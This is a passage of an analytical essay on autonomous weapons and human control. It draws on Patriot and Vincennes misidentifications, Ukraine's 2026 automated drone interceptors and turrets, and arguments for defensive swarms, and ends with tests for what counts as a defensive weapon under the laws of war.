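The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, conducted the most important American inquiry. Its full report is classified. According to SpaceNews, the board said in its published summary that commanders had given Patriot too much autonomy, which likely contributed to the shootdowns, and that the troops should have had more say in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of any way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board still called Patriot a "substantial success", because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

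Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that a robust fix had never attracted enough support. This is perhaps the most damaging finding, since the army sent Patriot to war knowing that it often failed to identify aircraft.

A review by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements in the invasion and called the rate unacceptable. That matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements, the other nine being missiles. With so few engagements, one more or one fewer mistake would have changed the rate a great deal. The rate is also a poor measure of how often Patriot misclassifies aircraft. Many coalition aircraft were flying while the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground, so almost any aircraft that Patriot mistook for a threat was bound to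 be friendly. In those conditions, even a low misclassification rate can lead to the deaths of several friendly crews.

The Tornado's crew died after people had accepted a wrong classification, so requiring somebody to press the button would not have saved them. More human involvement would have helped only if the operators had had better information or been readier to doubt the computer. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s wrote in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

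### The USS Vincennes

People made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

The captain of the Vincennes, not the ship's Aegis system, authorised the missile launch. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. Aegis recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. US Navy investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought that stress, and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected, may have played a major part in the mistake. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch.

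Supporters of automation can reasonably cite the Vincennes as evidence that human judgement does not guarantee safety. The crew had minutes instead of seconds, and the correct information was available on board. Whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner would have depended on the rules the crew had entered. A rule to shoot at any aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer radio warnings would have killed the same 290 people, because Flight 655 met both conditions.

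The Patriot and Vincennes cases suggest that the kind of target matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. Both people and machines find it hard to identify aircraft, and mistakes are deadly. Allowing a system to shoot only at missiles and drones makes misidentification and the resulting deaths less likely, provided that the system can tell these targets from crewed aircraft.

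### Ukraine's automated defences in 2026

Ukraine has a strong reason to automate its defences. Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at it in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones*. Most were either versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed, which flies to its target and explodes, or cheaper decoys.

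Ukraine's interceptor drones had been fairly effective. They had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, launching around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Most existing interceptors were too slow to catch these, the Kyiv Independent reported in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*.

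#### LITAVR

In July 2026 the Ukrainian company F-Drones announced what it called the first fully autonomous interceptor of its type, a version of its LITAVR drone. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *F-drones showed the operation of the world's first 100% autonomous copter drone-interceptor*, the drone needs only a target's coordinates from a radar. It takes off, plots a course, catches up with the target and locks on to it. A few hundred metres from the target, it slows down and follows it until an operator presses "Intercept", then completes the attack.

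The operator presses one button to launch the drone and another to approve the attack. The flight may be fully autonomous, but the weapon as the company demonstrated it has a human in the loop. The drone destroyed its target in a field test, and combat trials are still to come. 24 Kanal (2026), a Ukrainian news outlet, noted that nobody had independently confirmed the claim to be first.

The evidence from combat concerns other versions of the LITAVR. LB.ua's *NYT показало застосування дронів-перехоплювачів F7 Litavr із гелікоптера Мі-8 (відео)* (2026) describes New York Times footage of Ukrainian helicopters launching LITAVRs. Software guides these drones on their final approach, while the pilot controls only the speed. 24 Kanal reported that in August an anti-aircraft regiment rated a faster model, the LITAVR+, the best of the interceptors it tested for use against jet drones.

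A LITAVR+ has since shot down a jet-powered Geran-4, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *The Prytula Foundation showed the LITAVR+ system from F-Drones destroying a "Geran-4"*. The foundation provided video, but it is a charity that supplies the interceptors and was asking for donations to buy more. The interceptor described had remote pilots, so the report is not evidence that the July version works in combat.

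#### The Brave1 interceptor

A month before the LITAVR announcement, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that a company in Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, had automated 95% of an interception. According to his description, reported by RBC-Ukraine (2026), the operator watches the targets move in real time, picks one and orders the strike. The system then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, recognises it and homes in.

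24 Kanal says that the 95% covers the process from launch to destruction, but it is unclear whether this means a share of the time, the distance or the number of steps. The operator still selects the target and orders the attack, and those two steps determine whether this is an autonomous weapon. The figure matters less than it seems to, because a company could automate both steps and barely change the percentage.

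Fedorov said the system had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region and that Ukraine was expanding production. His claim is more substantial than a manufacturer's demonstration, but he gave no interception rate.

#### The gun turrets

The Sky Sentinel turrets are closer to the Phalanx. Each has a heavy machine gun, and by October 2026 Ukraine had installed twelve turrets in Kyiv, some on bridges. After a radar detects a target, a camera finds it, and software tracks it, allows for the wind and works out how far ahead to aim. Ukraine's air force confirmed that the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the larger and faster Geran-5.

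Sources differ on how much the operator does. The air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said the turrets "eliminate the human factor", according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*. The Bulgarian news site Taralej (2026) describes a gun without a human operator, while UNITED24 Media says an operator monitors the turret as it aims. All three accounts could be true if nobody has to aim the gun, but none makes clear whether someone must approve each burst. If no approval is needed, the turret is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

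Ihnat also gave the range as "about one kilometre plus", and only in favourable conditions and at a suitable angle of approach. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in about seven seconds. That would give an operator time to approve one burst, but probably not several against drones arriving together.

The short range also limits what the turrets can protect. Twelve turrets, each with a range of one kilometre, would cover about 38 square kilometres, less than 5% of Kyiv. The developers estimate that one city needs between 10 and 30 turrets, which makes sense for guarding power stations and bridges but not for covering a whole capital. The turrets are affordable, however. Each costs about $150,000 and can fire repeatedly, while Ukrainian experts estimate that a single jet drone costs between $100,000 and $200,000.

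Ihnat said the turrets were "not some kind of panacea" and that aircraft, especially F-16s, were the main defence against jet drones. Some pilots had shot down more than ten Shaheds in a single flight, often with cannon because they had so few missiles.

#### Interception rates

Ukrainian forces destroyed 871 (77.4%) of the 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds that Russia launched between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. They shot down or jammed 91% of the other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculated that this left 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others not shot down.

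The November figure, which covers all jet-powered Shaheds, may be an improvement. The General Staff had earlier reported intercepting nearly 60% of Geran-4s over three months, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*, but that figure covers only one model. Ukraine had previously intercepted around 95% of ordinary Shaheds.

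These figures come from a combatant and combine the results of fighter jets, missiles, jamming, machine-gun crews and interceptor drones. They show that jet drones are harder to stop, but not how much the turrets or the automated interceptors contributed. It would be more useful to know how many targets each turret engaged and hit, and how often it fired at a bird or a friendly aircraft.

#### The Dutch test

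In late September 2026 the Dutch software company Intelic tested a more automated process for intercepting drones at a disused airbase by the North Sea. Military Times reported that Intelic's software, Nexus, combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras to identify a mock enemy drone. A reconnaissance drone then checked the target with image recognition. After a person made the final decision to launch, an AI-guided interceptor brought the target down.

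Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said that the process could be fully autonomous. This is plausible because the software had already identified and checked the target before anyone approved the launch. Intelic is introducing its command software in Ukraine, where units sometimes still pass on decisions by phone or chat app. An Intelic engineer said that replacing these messages saves minutes. Units should be able to save much of that time while keeping a person to approve the launch, since the saving comes from getting information to that person sooner. The test involved one mock target, so it did not show whether one person could approve every launch if dozens of drones arrived together.

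## The argument that defence needs autonomous swarms

In the Dutch test, a person approved one launch against one mock target. Supporters of autonomous swarms think this arrangement will break down once attackers send drones by the hundred. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers can send more drones at once than people can deal with one by one.
2. Jamming cuts the radio link between a defending drone and its operator.
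3. Guided missiles cost so much that the defender runs out of them first.
4. Rivals will build autonomous swarms whatever anyone else decides.
5. Defenders therefore need large numbers of cheap drones that select their own targets.

Some supporters also want the defending swarm to strike the launchers, vehicles and troops behind an attack, because destroying those is more efficient than chasing each drone.

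### Who makes the argument

Robert Marks, a computer engineer at Baylor University in Texas who wrote *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020), compares two opposing swarms to two teams of gunslingers, each trying to shoot every member of the other. He argues that each drone has milliseconds to react, so people are too slow to control even one. Mind Matters' *Marks* (2021), which reports the comparison, also quotes General John Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, who asked an audience at West Point whether a human could pick out the right targets and then "make 100 individual decisions".

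The comparison with gunslingers overlooks the difference between choosing a target and shooting quickly. A gunslinger already knows whom he has to shoot and needs only to be fast. A drone that steers and fires in milliseconds is fast enough even if a person chose its target a minute earlier.

Ukrainian officials and developers make the more practical argument that automation removes human error from aiming and flying. But an operator still orders the attack in both the LITAVR that F-Drones demonstrated and the Brave1 system.

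Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons and the software that runs them. His 2025 talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, opens with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States uses up its precision munitions in eight days. Luckey argues that only AI and mass production can make up for China's larger forces. He adds that it is impossible to assign one person to each weapon in wars on this scale, and that an enemy can defeat a remotely piloted force by jamming it.

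Luckey would profit if governments agreed with him. *Demonstrating the Future of War* (2025), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises start-ups for using demonstrations of their own products to present military AI as a strategic necessity, and even as a condition of survival. Luckey's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but the eight days come from his own scenario, and he gives no source for them.

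His position on human control is also less strict than it sounds. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2022), he said that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop". Three years later he told his TED audience that he loved killer robots, and asked only that people take responsibility for each use of force. The two statements are compatible if having a human in the loop can mean that one person authorises a whole engagement.

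American plans for using autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan go beyond air defence. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years to counter China's numerical advantage. Admiral Samuel Paparo, as head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned weapons to gain a month to bring up everything else. These weapons would have to stop ships carrying soldiers. The Nation (2024) describes other American strategists who want self-directed swarms that change their tactics collectively, rather than robots that assist human-led teams.

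Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reluctantly accepts part of the argument. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that autonomous weapons have legitimate defensive uses, and that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan. He also thinks defenders will need comparably powerful AI to counter an enemy's AI-built drones. But he fears these weapons in anyone's hands and urges democracies not to rush into using them. Business Today (2026) reported in March that Anthropic would not allow its technology in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

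### A hundred drones in a hundred seconds

Suppose that a hundred drones fly towards a power station at 50 metres a second, and that radar detects them all at five kilometres. The defenders have 100 seconds. If each of five operators needs ten seconds to check a drone and approve an interceptor, together they can deal with 50 drones in that time, and the other 50 reach the power station before anyone has approved a shot at them.

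Now suppose one officer looks at the whole formation and authorises the battery to engage all of it. Software assigns an interceptor to each drone. If each shot succeeds 80% of the time, the first 100 interceptors leave about 20 drones flying. Another 20 interceptors leave about four, which get through.

Both rounds fit into the time available. An interceptor flying at 80 metres a second meets the drones after about 38 seconds. If the battery then needs five seconds to see which drones survived, the second round meets the survivors at about 65 seconds, while they are still 1.7 kilometres away.

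The five operators would destroy slightly fewer drones than they approved, because some of their interceptors would miss too. With two shots at each approved drone, they would destroy 48 and let 52 through, compared with four under autonomous defence, which is a very large difference for a power station.

Four is an average. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all hundred drones is below 2%. Assuming independence is generous, because identical interceptors tend to fail in the same ways. An attacker's manoeuvre that throws off one interceptor's software will probably throw off most of the others, and far more than four drones could arrive.

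The defenders could instead hire more operators. The number they need is the number of drones times their speed times the seconds per approval, divided by the detection distance. Here that is 100 × 50 × 10 ÷ 5,000, or ten operators. Every ten more drones therefore require one more operator, while using up twelve interceptors, and there is no critical size of attack at which human approval collapses.

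Keeping ten operators on duty at one power station takes about 50 people, because each post needs about five to cover every hour of the week with leave and training. The number nearly triples against jet-powered drones flying at 500 kilometres an hour. A country with hundreds of sites to protect and a shortage of soldiers can't find enough operators.

The calculation is therefore a good argument for letting a machine assign interceptors to drones, but not for removing people. The officer who authorised the engagement made a real decision, because she could see a hundred objects approaching in formation and check that no friendly aircraft were due. By Robert in den Bosch's test for target groups, her battery may not count as an autonomous weapon, because her own side identified this particular formation.

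She could also have gone to bed after setting the battery to fire at anything that matched its target profile. It would destroy the same 96 drones, so saturation alone gives no reason to prefer this arrangement to one in which the officer stays awake and watches.

Approving groups gets harder if the drones arrive from all sides. Twenty groups of five would need 20 approvals, which would take five operators 40 seconds. That leaves a minute for the interceptors, enough for two rounds, although the second would meet the last groups only about a kilometre away. A gun that opens fire at one kilometre has only 20 seconds for both approval and firing, so somebody has to make the decision before the attack begins, as Phalanx crews do when they switch on automatic mode.

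### What jamming does and does not justify

A jammer drowns out an operator's signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Luckey objects to remote control because a drone that needs a person's approval is useless if it can't receive that approval.

The effect of jamming depends heavily on where the drone is, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If an interceptor is two kilometres from its operator and 20 from the enemy's jammer, the jammer needs a hundred times the operator's power to reach the interceptor with an equally strong signal. Attackers can shorten that distance by mounting jammers on some of their drones, but a defender whose interceptors stay near their operators still starts with a considerable advantage.

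The defender can also avoid jamming by having an officer approve the target before launch, over a cable to the launcher. The interceptor then homes in with its own sensors, like the missiles that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. The LITAVR that F-Drones demonstrated instead needs its operator's approval near the target, when it is furthest from its launch site. Moving the approval to the launch would make the drone harder to jam, but the operator would lose the last close look through the camera.

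So jamming gives defenders a strong reason to let interceptors steer themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them choose what to attack. The reason to let a drone choose is stronger when it flies 50 kilometres into enemy territory to look for a target, because its operator is far away, the enemy's jammers are near, and nobody could have approved the target before it was found.

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

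The premise about cost has the best evidence. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million, 20 to 40 times as much as a jet-powered attack drone, which costs $100,000 to $200,000. Russia also launches thousands of attack drones a month, while factories make hundreds of Patriot missiles a year.

If each shot succeeds 80% of the time, a defender needs an average of 1.25 shots to destroy a drone. The defender therefore spends less than the drone's price only if each interceptor costs less than 80% of that price. For a jet drone, that limit is $80,000 to $160,000. Ukrainian interceptors for ordinary Shaheds sell for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, the defender would spend $6,250 per drone destroyed, much less than the tens of thousands of dollars an ordinary Shahed costs. Jet drones are likely to narrow that margin because faster interceptors cost more.

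A gun is even more cost-effective, as long as its targets come within range. Excluding ammunition, a Sky Sentinel turret pays for itself after shooting down one or two jet drones.

These ratios show which side is likely to run out first, but not whether a given shot is worthwhile. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a power station's transformers and the defender has another missile for tomorrow.

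Interceptors can be cheap without being autonomous, however. Ukraine's had already destroyed thousands of drones before F-Drones announced its autonomous version. Automation reduces the number of pilots needed. If a person had to fly each interceptor by hand, the first round against a hundred drones would need a hundred pilots at once. Luckey is right that no army can staff its defences that way, but software that flies the interceptor solves the staffing problem whether a person or a machine selected the target.

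His figure of eight days of munitions is also weak evidence about air defence, because the precision munitions that run out in a war over Taiwan would include weapons for sinking ships. A shortage of those would be a reason to build cheaper ones in larger numbers.

### A simulated swarm around a base

Simulations offer some evidence on how a defensive swarm might perform. *Defensive Swarm* (Padgett, 2017), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, models a remote outpost at the centre of a square 7.5 miles across. Up to 50 snipers, 50 mortar teams and ten enemy drones approach from the edges. Between 20 and 300 small quadcopters defend the outpost, some carrying two grenades each.

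The model runs in 15-second steps, none of which requires a person's approval. At each step, a patrolling drone searches one small patch of ground and reports what it finds to a control program at the base. The program ranks the threats, with snipers first, and sends the nearest drones to follow or bomb them. Several drones can also hover over a mortar's muzzle so that the shell explodes when it hits them.

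Padgett ran the simulation 78,580 times, varying the swarm's size, the share of armed drones, the number of enemies and the search pattern.

| Arrangement of the swarm | Average share of enemies stopped |
|---|---|
| Each drone patrols its own sector, with armed drones already flying | 79.6% |
| Drones search at random | 45.4% |
| Each drone patrols its own sector, with armed drones waiting on the ground | 44% |

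The averages include many swarms that were too small to work. Swarms of fewer than 140 drones rarely stopped as many as half of the enemies. Swarms of 220 drones, at least 40% of them armed, stopped 90% or more. Padgett estimated that stopping 95% would take about 260 drones over the 46 square miles they patrolled, or 5.62 per square mile. Swarm density mattered more than the number of attackers, because 50 drones might never find a lone sniper.

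Some of his assumptions favour the swarm. He let the drones fly for an hour, although the commercial model he based them on managed 28 minutes, and no enemy tried to jam the drones or shoot them down. Other assumptions work against the swarm. Snipers could hide from the drones among trees, the base's own soldiers never spotted a sniper or a mortar, and every enemy shot hit. It is hard to say which set matters more.

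More importantly, the simulation doesn't test the argument for autonomy, because Padgett never compared his swarm with one whose drones need a person's approval to attack. Keeping the armed drones on the ground cut the result from 79.6% to 44%, so delay clearly hurts performance, but that delay came from flying time rather than from waiting for a person to decide. He also didn't simulate a saturation attack. No run had more than ten enemy drones, and they could only watch the base.

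The design also depends heavily on radio. Each drone checks with the control program before each move to find out which patches the others have searched, and the program selects which drones attack. Padgett considered removing this central controller but concluded that the swarm probably needed it to reassign armed drones as new threats appeared. A jammer that cut the drones off from the base would therefore disable much of this swarm, even though it has no human operators. Drones that coordinate directly with their neighbours would be harder to jam because their signals travel shorter distances, but every swarm needs some communication to coordinate.

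### Guns, microwaves and shelters

Field exercises have mostly tested mixtures of weapons rather than defensive swarms. In the Pentagon demonstration described in Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars*, eight systems faced up to 50 drones of different types that attacked at once, from different directions and at different speeds. The defences included machine guns, missiles and jammers.

NATO took the same approach in a 2026 test in Romania. The test linked radars, acoustic sensors, jammers and several kinds of weapon across a 2.5-kilometre area, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *NATO Tests Layered C-UAS Architecture in Romania Under Eastern Sentry*. NATO Allied Command Transformation says the aim was to see how well they worked as one defence. Drones flew over the Black Sea in patterns meant to resemble a swarm's. This tested the defenders' sensors reasonably well but didn't show how the defence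 would cope with drones that react to losses.

The Dutch frigate Evertsen practised against simulated swarms off Wales in late 2025. Over three days it faced target drones, an uncrewed boat and virtual drones, according to ASDNews' *Dutch Navy Shoots Down Swarms of Drones During 1st International Sharpshooter Exercise* (2025). The exercise is encouraging for crewed defences, since the Dutch navy designed this class of ship to fight aircraft and missiles, although virtual drones test a crew's decisions more than its guns.

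Detecting drones may be a more urgent problem than deciding whether to shoot them. Mönch reported that most systems had difficulty with detection during the swarm demonstration at an earlier NATO exercise, which included a simulated attack by 250 drones. If the power station's radar detects the hundred drones at two kilometres instead of five, the defenders have 40 seconds, and five operators can approve only 20 shots. An autonomous battery still has time for two rounds, though the drones are only about 600 metres from the station when the second reaches them. Late detection therefore limits the operators far more than the autonomous battery, and better sensors would restore the time they lose.

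Jamming can help the defence too. If it stops half of the hundred drones early on, the five operators have time to approve shots at the remaining 50. With two shots at each, about two drones get through, fewer than got past the autonomous battery without jamming. However, jamming does little against drones that need neither a radio link nor satellite navigation, and attackers have good reason to build those.

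High-power microwaves damage a drone's electronics, so they could work on drones that are unaffected by jamming. One burst can disable several drones at once, so a single human decision can cover many targets. 19FortyFive reports that China claims to be fielding such a weapon, the Hurricane 3000, specifically against swarms. However, microwaves have a short range and can also damage friendly interceptors flying among the enemy drones.

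Shelters need no targeting decisions. Padgett's review of earlier work on air bases lists concealment, hardened buildings and dispersing aircraft among the usual protections. He doubted that they suited remote outposts, because of the cost and the operational limits. They suit a power station better. Concrete around the transformers could keep four drones that get through from doing serious damage, but nobody can cover a whole city in concrete.

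None of these defences would stop a large attack by itself, but together they leave interceptors fewer drones to deal with, so people have fewer decisions to make in a hurry. How much autonomy a defender needs therefore depends partly on how much it has spent on these defences.

### Whether rivals' swarms call for swarms in return

Mind Matters (2020) summarises an article in which Marks argued that the United States must stay competitive in military AI despite calls for a ban. In an interview with Marks republished by Mind Matters (2022), the interviewer, Gretchen Huizinga, said that people who oppose these weapons overlook the fact that others are making them.

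Proponents are right that rivals are building autonomous swarms. DroneXL (2026) points out that the United States is also building the kind of swarm that Amodei warns about, and that SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon challenge. The United States is therefore one of the rivals in this premise, although its defenders cite the premise most often.

Defenders therefore need some way to stop swarms, but they don't necessarily need similar swarms to do it. Armies stop tanks with mines and missiles as well as with other tanks, and defenders can use guns or microwave weapons against swarms.

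Amodei would reply that these countermeasures won't keep up unless the defender's AI is as powerful as the attacker's. He means future systems that can design better drones, speed up their manufacture and direct them all. This is plausible, since a defence planned by weaker AI might lose even with good equipment. But a defender could use powerful AI to design interceptors and plan their flights while officers still authorised each engagement. So his argument supports matching the attacker's AI more directly than it supports letting weapons choose targets.

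Marks himself has compared autonomous weapons to nuclear warheads, which a country needs to counter an enemy's but tries to avoid using. This deterrence argument fits badly with the case for air defence, because an interceptor has to be used to stop an attack.

### From the drones to the people behind them

Attacking whatever launches the drones makes military sense. Suppose a truck launches five drones every night. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of success, the defenders use about six a night, and occasionally a drone gets through. Destroying the truck would stop these attacks and save the interceptors.

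Autonomous weapons that do this kind of work already exist. Marks cites Israel's Harpy, which circles over a battlefield until a radar beam hits it, then follows the beam back and destroys the radar. Luckey points to radar-seeking missiles, Aegis and the guns that protect warships as proof that it is too late to refuse autonomous weapons. But the use of automatic guns to defend a ship from missiles doesn't establish that a drone may hunt soldiers in a valley.

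The argument from time pressure is much weaker when the targets are people on foot. In Padgett's simulation, snipers walk at four miles an hour and need about 45 minutes to get from the edge of the patrolled area to within range of the base. Mortar teams wait ten minutes after setting up before they fire. The heaviest attack he simulated had 100 snipers and mortars, and most runs lasted about 75 minutes. One officer approving every strike would have an average of 45 seconds per target, and three officers sharing the work would have more than two minutes per target. Targets wouldn't arrive at such even intervals, but officers would still have far more time than if a hundred drones arrived in a hundred seconds.

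An American military exercise that Mind Matters describes alongside Murray's question was also a search for people. In August 2020, several dozen drones and small ground robots looked for mock terrorists among buildings near Seattle. No operator could watch so many robots closely, so they had instructions to find and eliminate the enemy when necessary. The problem came from the number of robots the military sent, not from an enemy attack, so an army can avoid it by sending fewer robots or by arming only some of those that search.

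Identifying people is also much harder than identifying drones. In Padgett's simulation, the drones follow a person they can't yet classify, and each attempt to match a sniper to a stored template before he shoots has a 65% chance of success. Padgett mentions that such a person might be a hiker, but the simulation includes no hikers, so it can't show whether the swarm would bomb one. Marks maintains that the danger lies in whether a weapon does "what it was designed to do and no more", and the simulation can't test the "no more" part. Padgett acknowledges that such a system might attack civilians by mistake, and he recommends using it at first only in remote places with few civilians.

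Mobile launchers are the hardest case for opponents of autonomy. Suppose a truck launches drones from 40 kilometres away and drives off ten minutes later. A defending drone is circling nearby, but jamming has cut its link. If it needs an operator's approval to strike, the truck escapes and launches again the next day. Nobody could have picked out this particular truck in advance, so only a drone that selects its own target could hit it before it leaves.

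The need for autonomy is real, but the target is a vehicle. Even Stuart Russell says in *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (Freedberg, 2019) that he is "not too worried" about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks, as opposed to tiny drones that hunt people. A launcher with a distinctive shape might make an acceptable target profile for a drone that its operators cannot contact. If the enemy launches from ordinary lorries, the profile will also match civilian ones, and the drone would need to have seen the launch to tell them apart.

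An invasion of Taiwan is a weaker case for removing humans from targeting decisions than Luckey suggests. A landing ship travelling at 15 knots would take between four and five hours to cross the strait at its narrowest point, where it is about 130 kilometres wide. Officers would have time to identify the fleet and assign each drone a target before launch, so the drones could still attack if jamming later cut their links. The attacks would kill many of the soldiers on board, but people would have chosen the ships. Once soldiers were ashore in residential streets, a jammed drone would have to distinguish them from residents by itself, and the defenders would have their own troops there to fight them.

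## Where defence ends and offence begins

Supporters use the word "defensive" for both a gun that shoots down a missile and a drone that hunts the soldiers who launched it. The label matters because some opponents of autonomous weapons are willing to accept defensive ones. In 2015 an open letter, eventually signed by more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". When a critic pointed out that navies already use the Phalanx gun, one of the letter's organisers replied in The Conversation that the Phalanx is defensive and that the signatories had nothing against defensive weapons, but he did not say what makes a weapon defensive.

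### Five tests

One possible test counts a weapon as defensive if it attacks only other weapons, such as missiles and drones, and not people. General John Murray seemed to have this in mind when he asked how much human involvement "non-lethal decisions" need. Osborn, in *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense*, took him to mean that destroying a drone is non-lethal because nobody is on board. That is mostly right, but falling debris could kill people, and the weapon could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

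Another test is whether the weapon stays over its own side's territory. A third is whether it acts only after an attack has begun. The fourth is whether its design makes it unsuited to offence. The Phalanx passes this test because its short range makes it a poor weapon for an invasion.

The last test depends only on whether the side using the weapon is fighting a just war. If Russia's invasion of Ukraine is unjust, a Ukrainian strike on a drone factory deep inside Russia is defensive by this test, while a Russian gun that shoots down Ukrainian drones over Crimea is not.

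Governments and campaigners have sometimes combined these tests. The Pentagon's 2012 category of "local defense", for example, drew on target, place and timing.

The table applies the tests to seven cases. The interceptor swarm guards a power station. In the third case, an interceptor follows a small bomber drone that has dropped its grenades and is flying back to its crew for more. The swarm in the next two cases attacks any person or vehicle that enters a marked strip of land.

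| Case | Attacks weapons, not people? | Stays over its own territory? | Acts only after an attack begins? | Designed for defence? | Side fighting a just war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Yes | Unclear, since the ship may be off an enemy coast | Yes | Yes | Depends on the war |
| Interceptor swarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though similar drones could ram vehicles | Depends on the war |
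| Interceptor that follows a drone back to its crew | No | No, if the crew is across the front line | Yes | Yes | Depends on the war |
| Swarm over a strip of its own land | No | Yes | Unclear, since entering is not attacking | Unclear | Depends on the war |
| Same swarm over occupied land | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Usually no |
| Strike on launchers before they fire | Partly, since crews stand nearby | No | No | No | Depends on the war |
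| Border sentry gun | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes, since it cannot advance | Depends, and there may be no war |

### Where the tests disagree

The last two rows show the sharpest disagreement. Someone who cares only about territory would allow the sentry gun and forbid the strike on the launchers, while someone who cares only about targets would forbid the sentry gun and might allow the strike, at least if the launchers stood far from their crews. Both could say they support defensive weapons and oppose offensive ones.

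The interceptor that follows a drone home shows why design is a weak test of whether a weapon is defensive. Engineers built it to destroy drones, and it may differ from an ordinary interceptor only in how long it pursues them. The defenders may lawfully attack the drone's crew, who are enemy soldiers. But the interceptor treats anyone standing where the drone lands as crew, which could include a farmer if the drone lands in a farmyard.

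The two strips have identical drones and target profiles and differ only in who owns the land. A villager walking through the occupied strip is no more of an attacker than one walking through the other strip, and is probably more likely to be there, because people live on occupied land. Location therefore helps establish who is entitled to be there, but it is very weak evidence of whether the people the swarm kills were attacking anyone. States also disagree about which land is theirs. Russia claims to have annexed four regions of Ukraine, so by its own account a Russian swarm there would be defending Russian territory.

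The just war test has a similar problem. It may well give the right moral answer, but every government believes, or says, that its own war is just, so a rule based on this test would restrain nobody.

A rule requiring weapons to pass the first four tests would permit only the interceptor swarm and, if the waters around a ship count as its own side's territory, the ship's gun. It would rule out the drone that hunts a mobile launcher after losing its link, which is the strongest case for autonomy outside air defence. A rule based on the target test alone could still permit that drone. The ICRC (2026) takes roughly this approach, since its proposals depend on what a weapon attacks and make no exception for weapons that stay within their own side's territory.

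### Why the law makes no exception for defence

IHL still applies to a weapon that passes any of these tests. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on choosing targets, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A battery that fires at incoming drones is therefore carrying out an attack, and its users have the same duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions as the soldiers who launched the drones.

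The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* warns against applying that definition to every rule that mentions attacks, notably in Geneva Law, the branch that protects particular persons and objects. However, the wording is clear for the rules on targeting.

The Protocol also rules out two other grounds for an exemption. Article 49(2) applies the rules to attacks in any territory, including a state's own territory when the enemy controls it. Under the preamble, the protections apply whatever cause each side is fighting for. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding on everyone.

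Defence does not relax the rules of war, because if it did, both sides would claim to be defending themselves. Russia invoked the right of self-defence in the UN Charter when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even an aggressor's army spends much of its time defending trenches, depots and airfields. Under Article 31 of the International Criminal Court's statute, taking part in a defensive operation does not in itself exempt a person from criminal responsibility.

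A defender's reasons still count when commanders apply the rules. Suppose an attack drone is heading for a power station and will cross a crowded street, then an empty field. Shooting it down over the street could kill people. If the drone flies at 50 metres a second, waiting five seconds moves the falling debris 250 metres, perhaps far enough to reach the field. The duty to take precautions requires the officer in charge of the battery to wait if it can still hit the drone in time. If it cannot, she has to weigh the danger to the street against what the drone would do to the station, even though the battery is defensive. She may fire if the expected harm is not excessive.

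### Landmines

Armies have used anti-personnel mines, a defensive weapon that acts without a human operator, for more than a century. Soldiers usually lay them on land they hold, and the mines do nothing until somebody comes. They pass the test of territory and arguably those of timing and design. They clearly fail the target test, which was enough for most of the world's governments to ban them.

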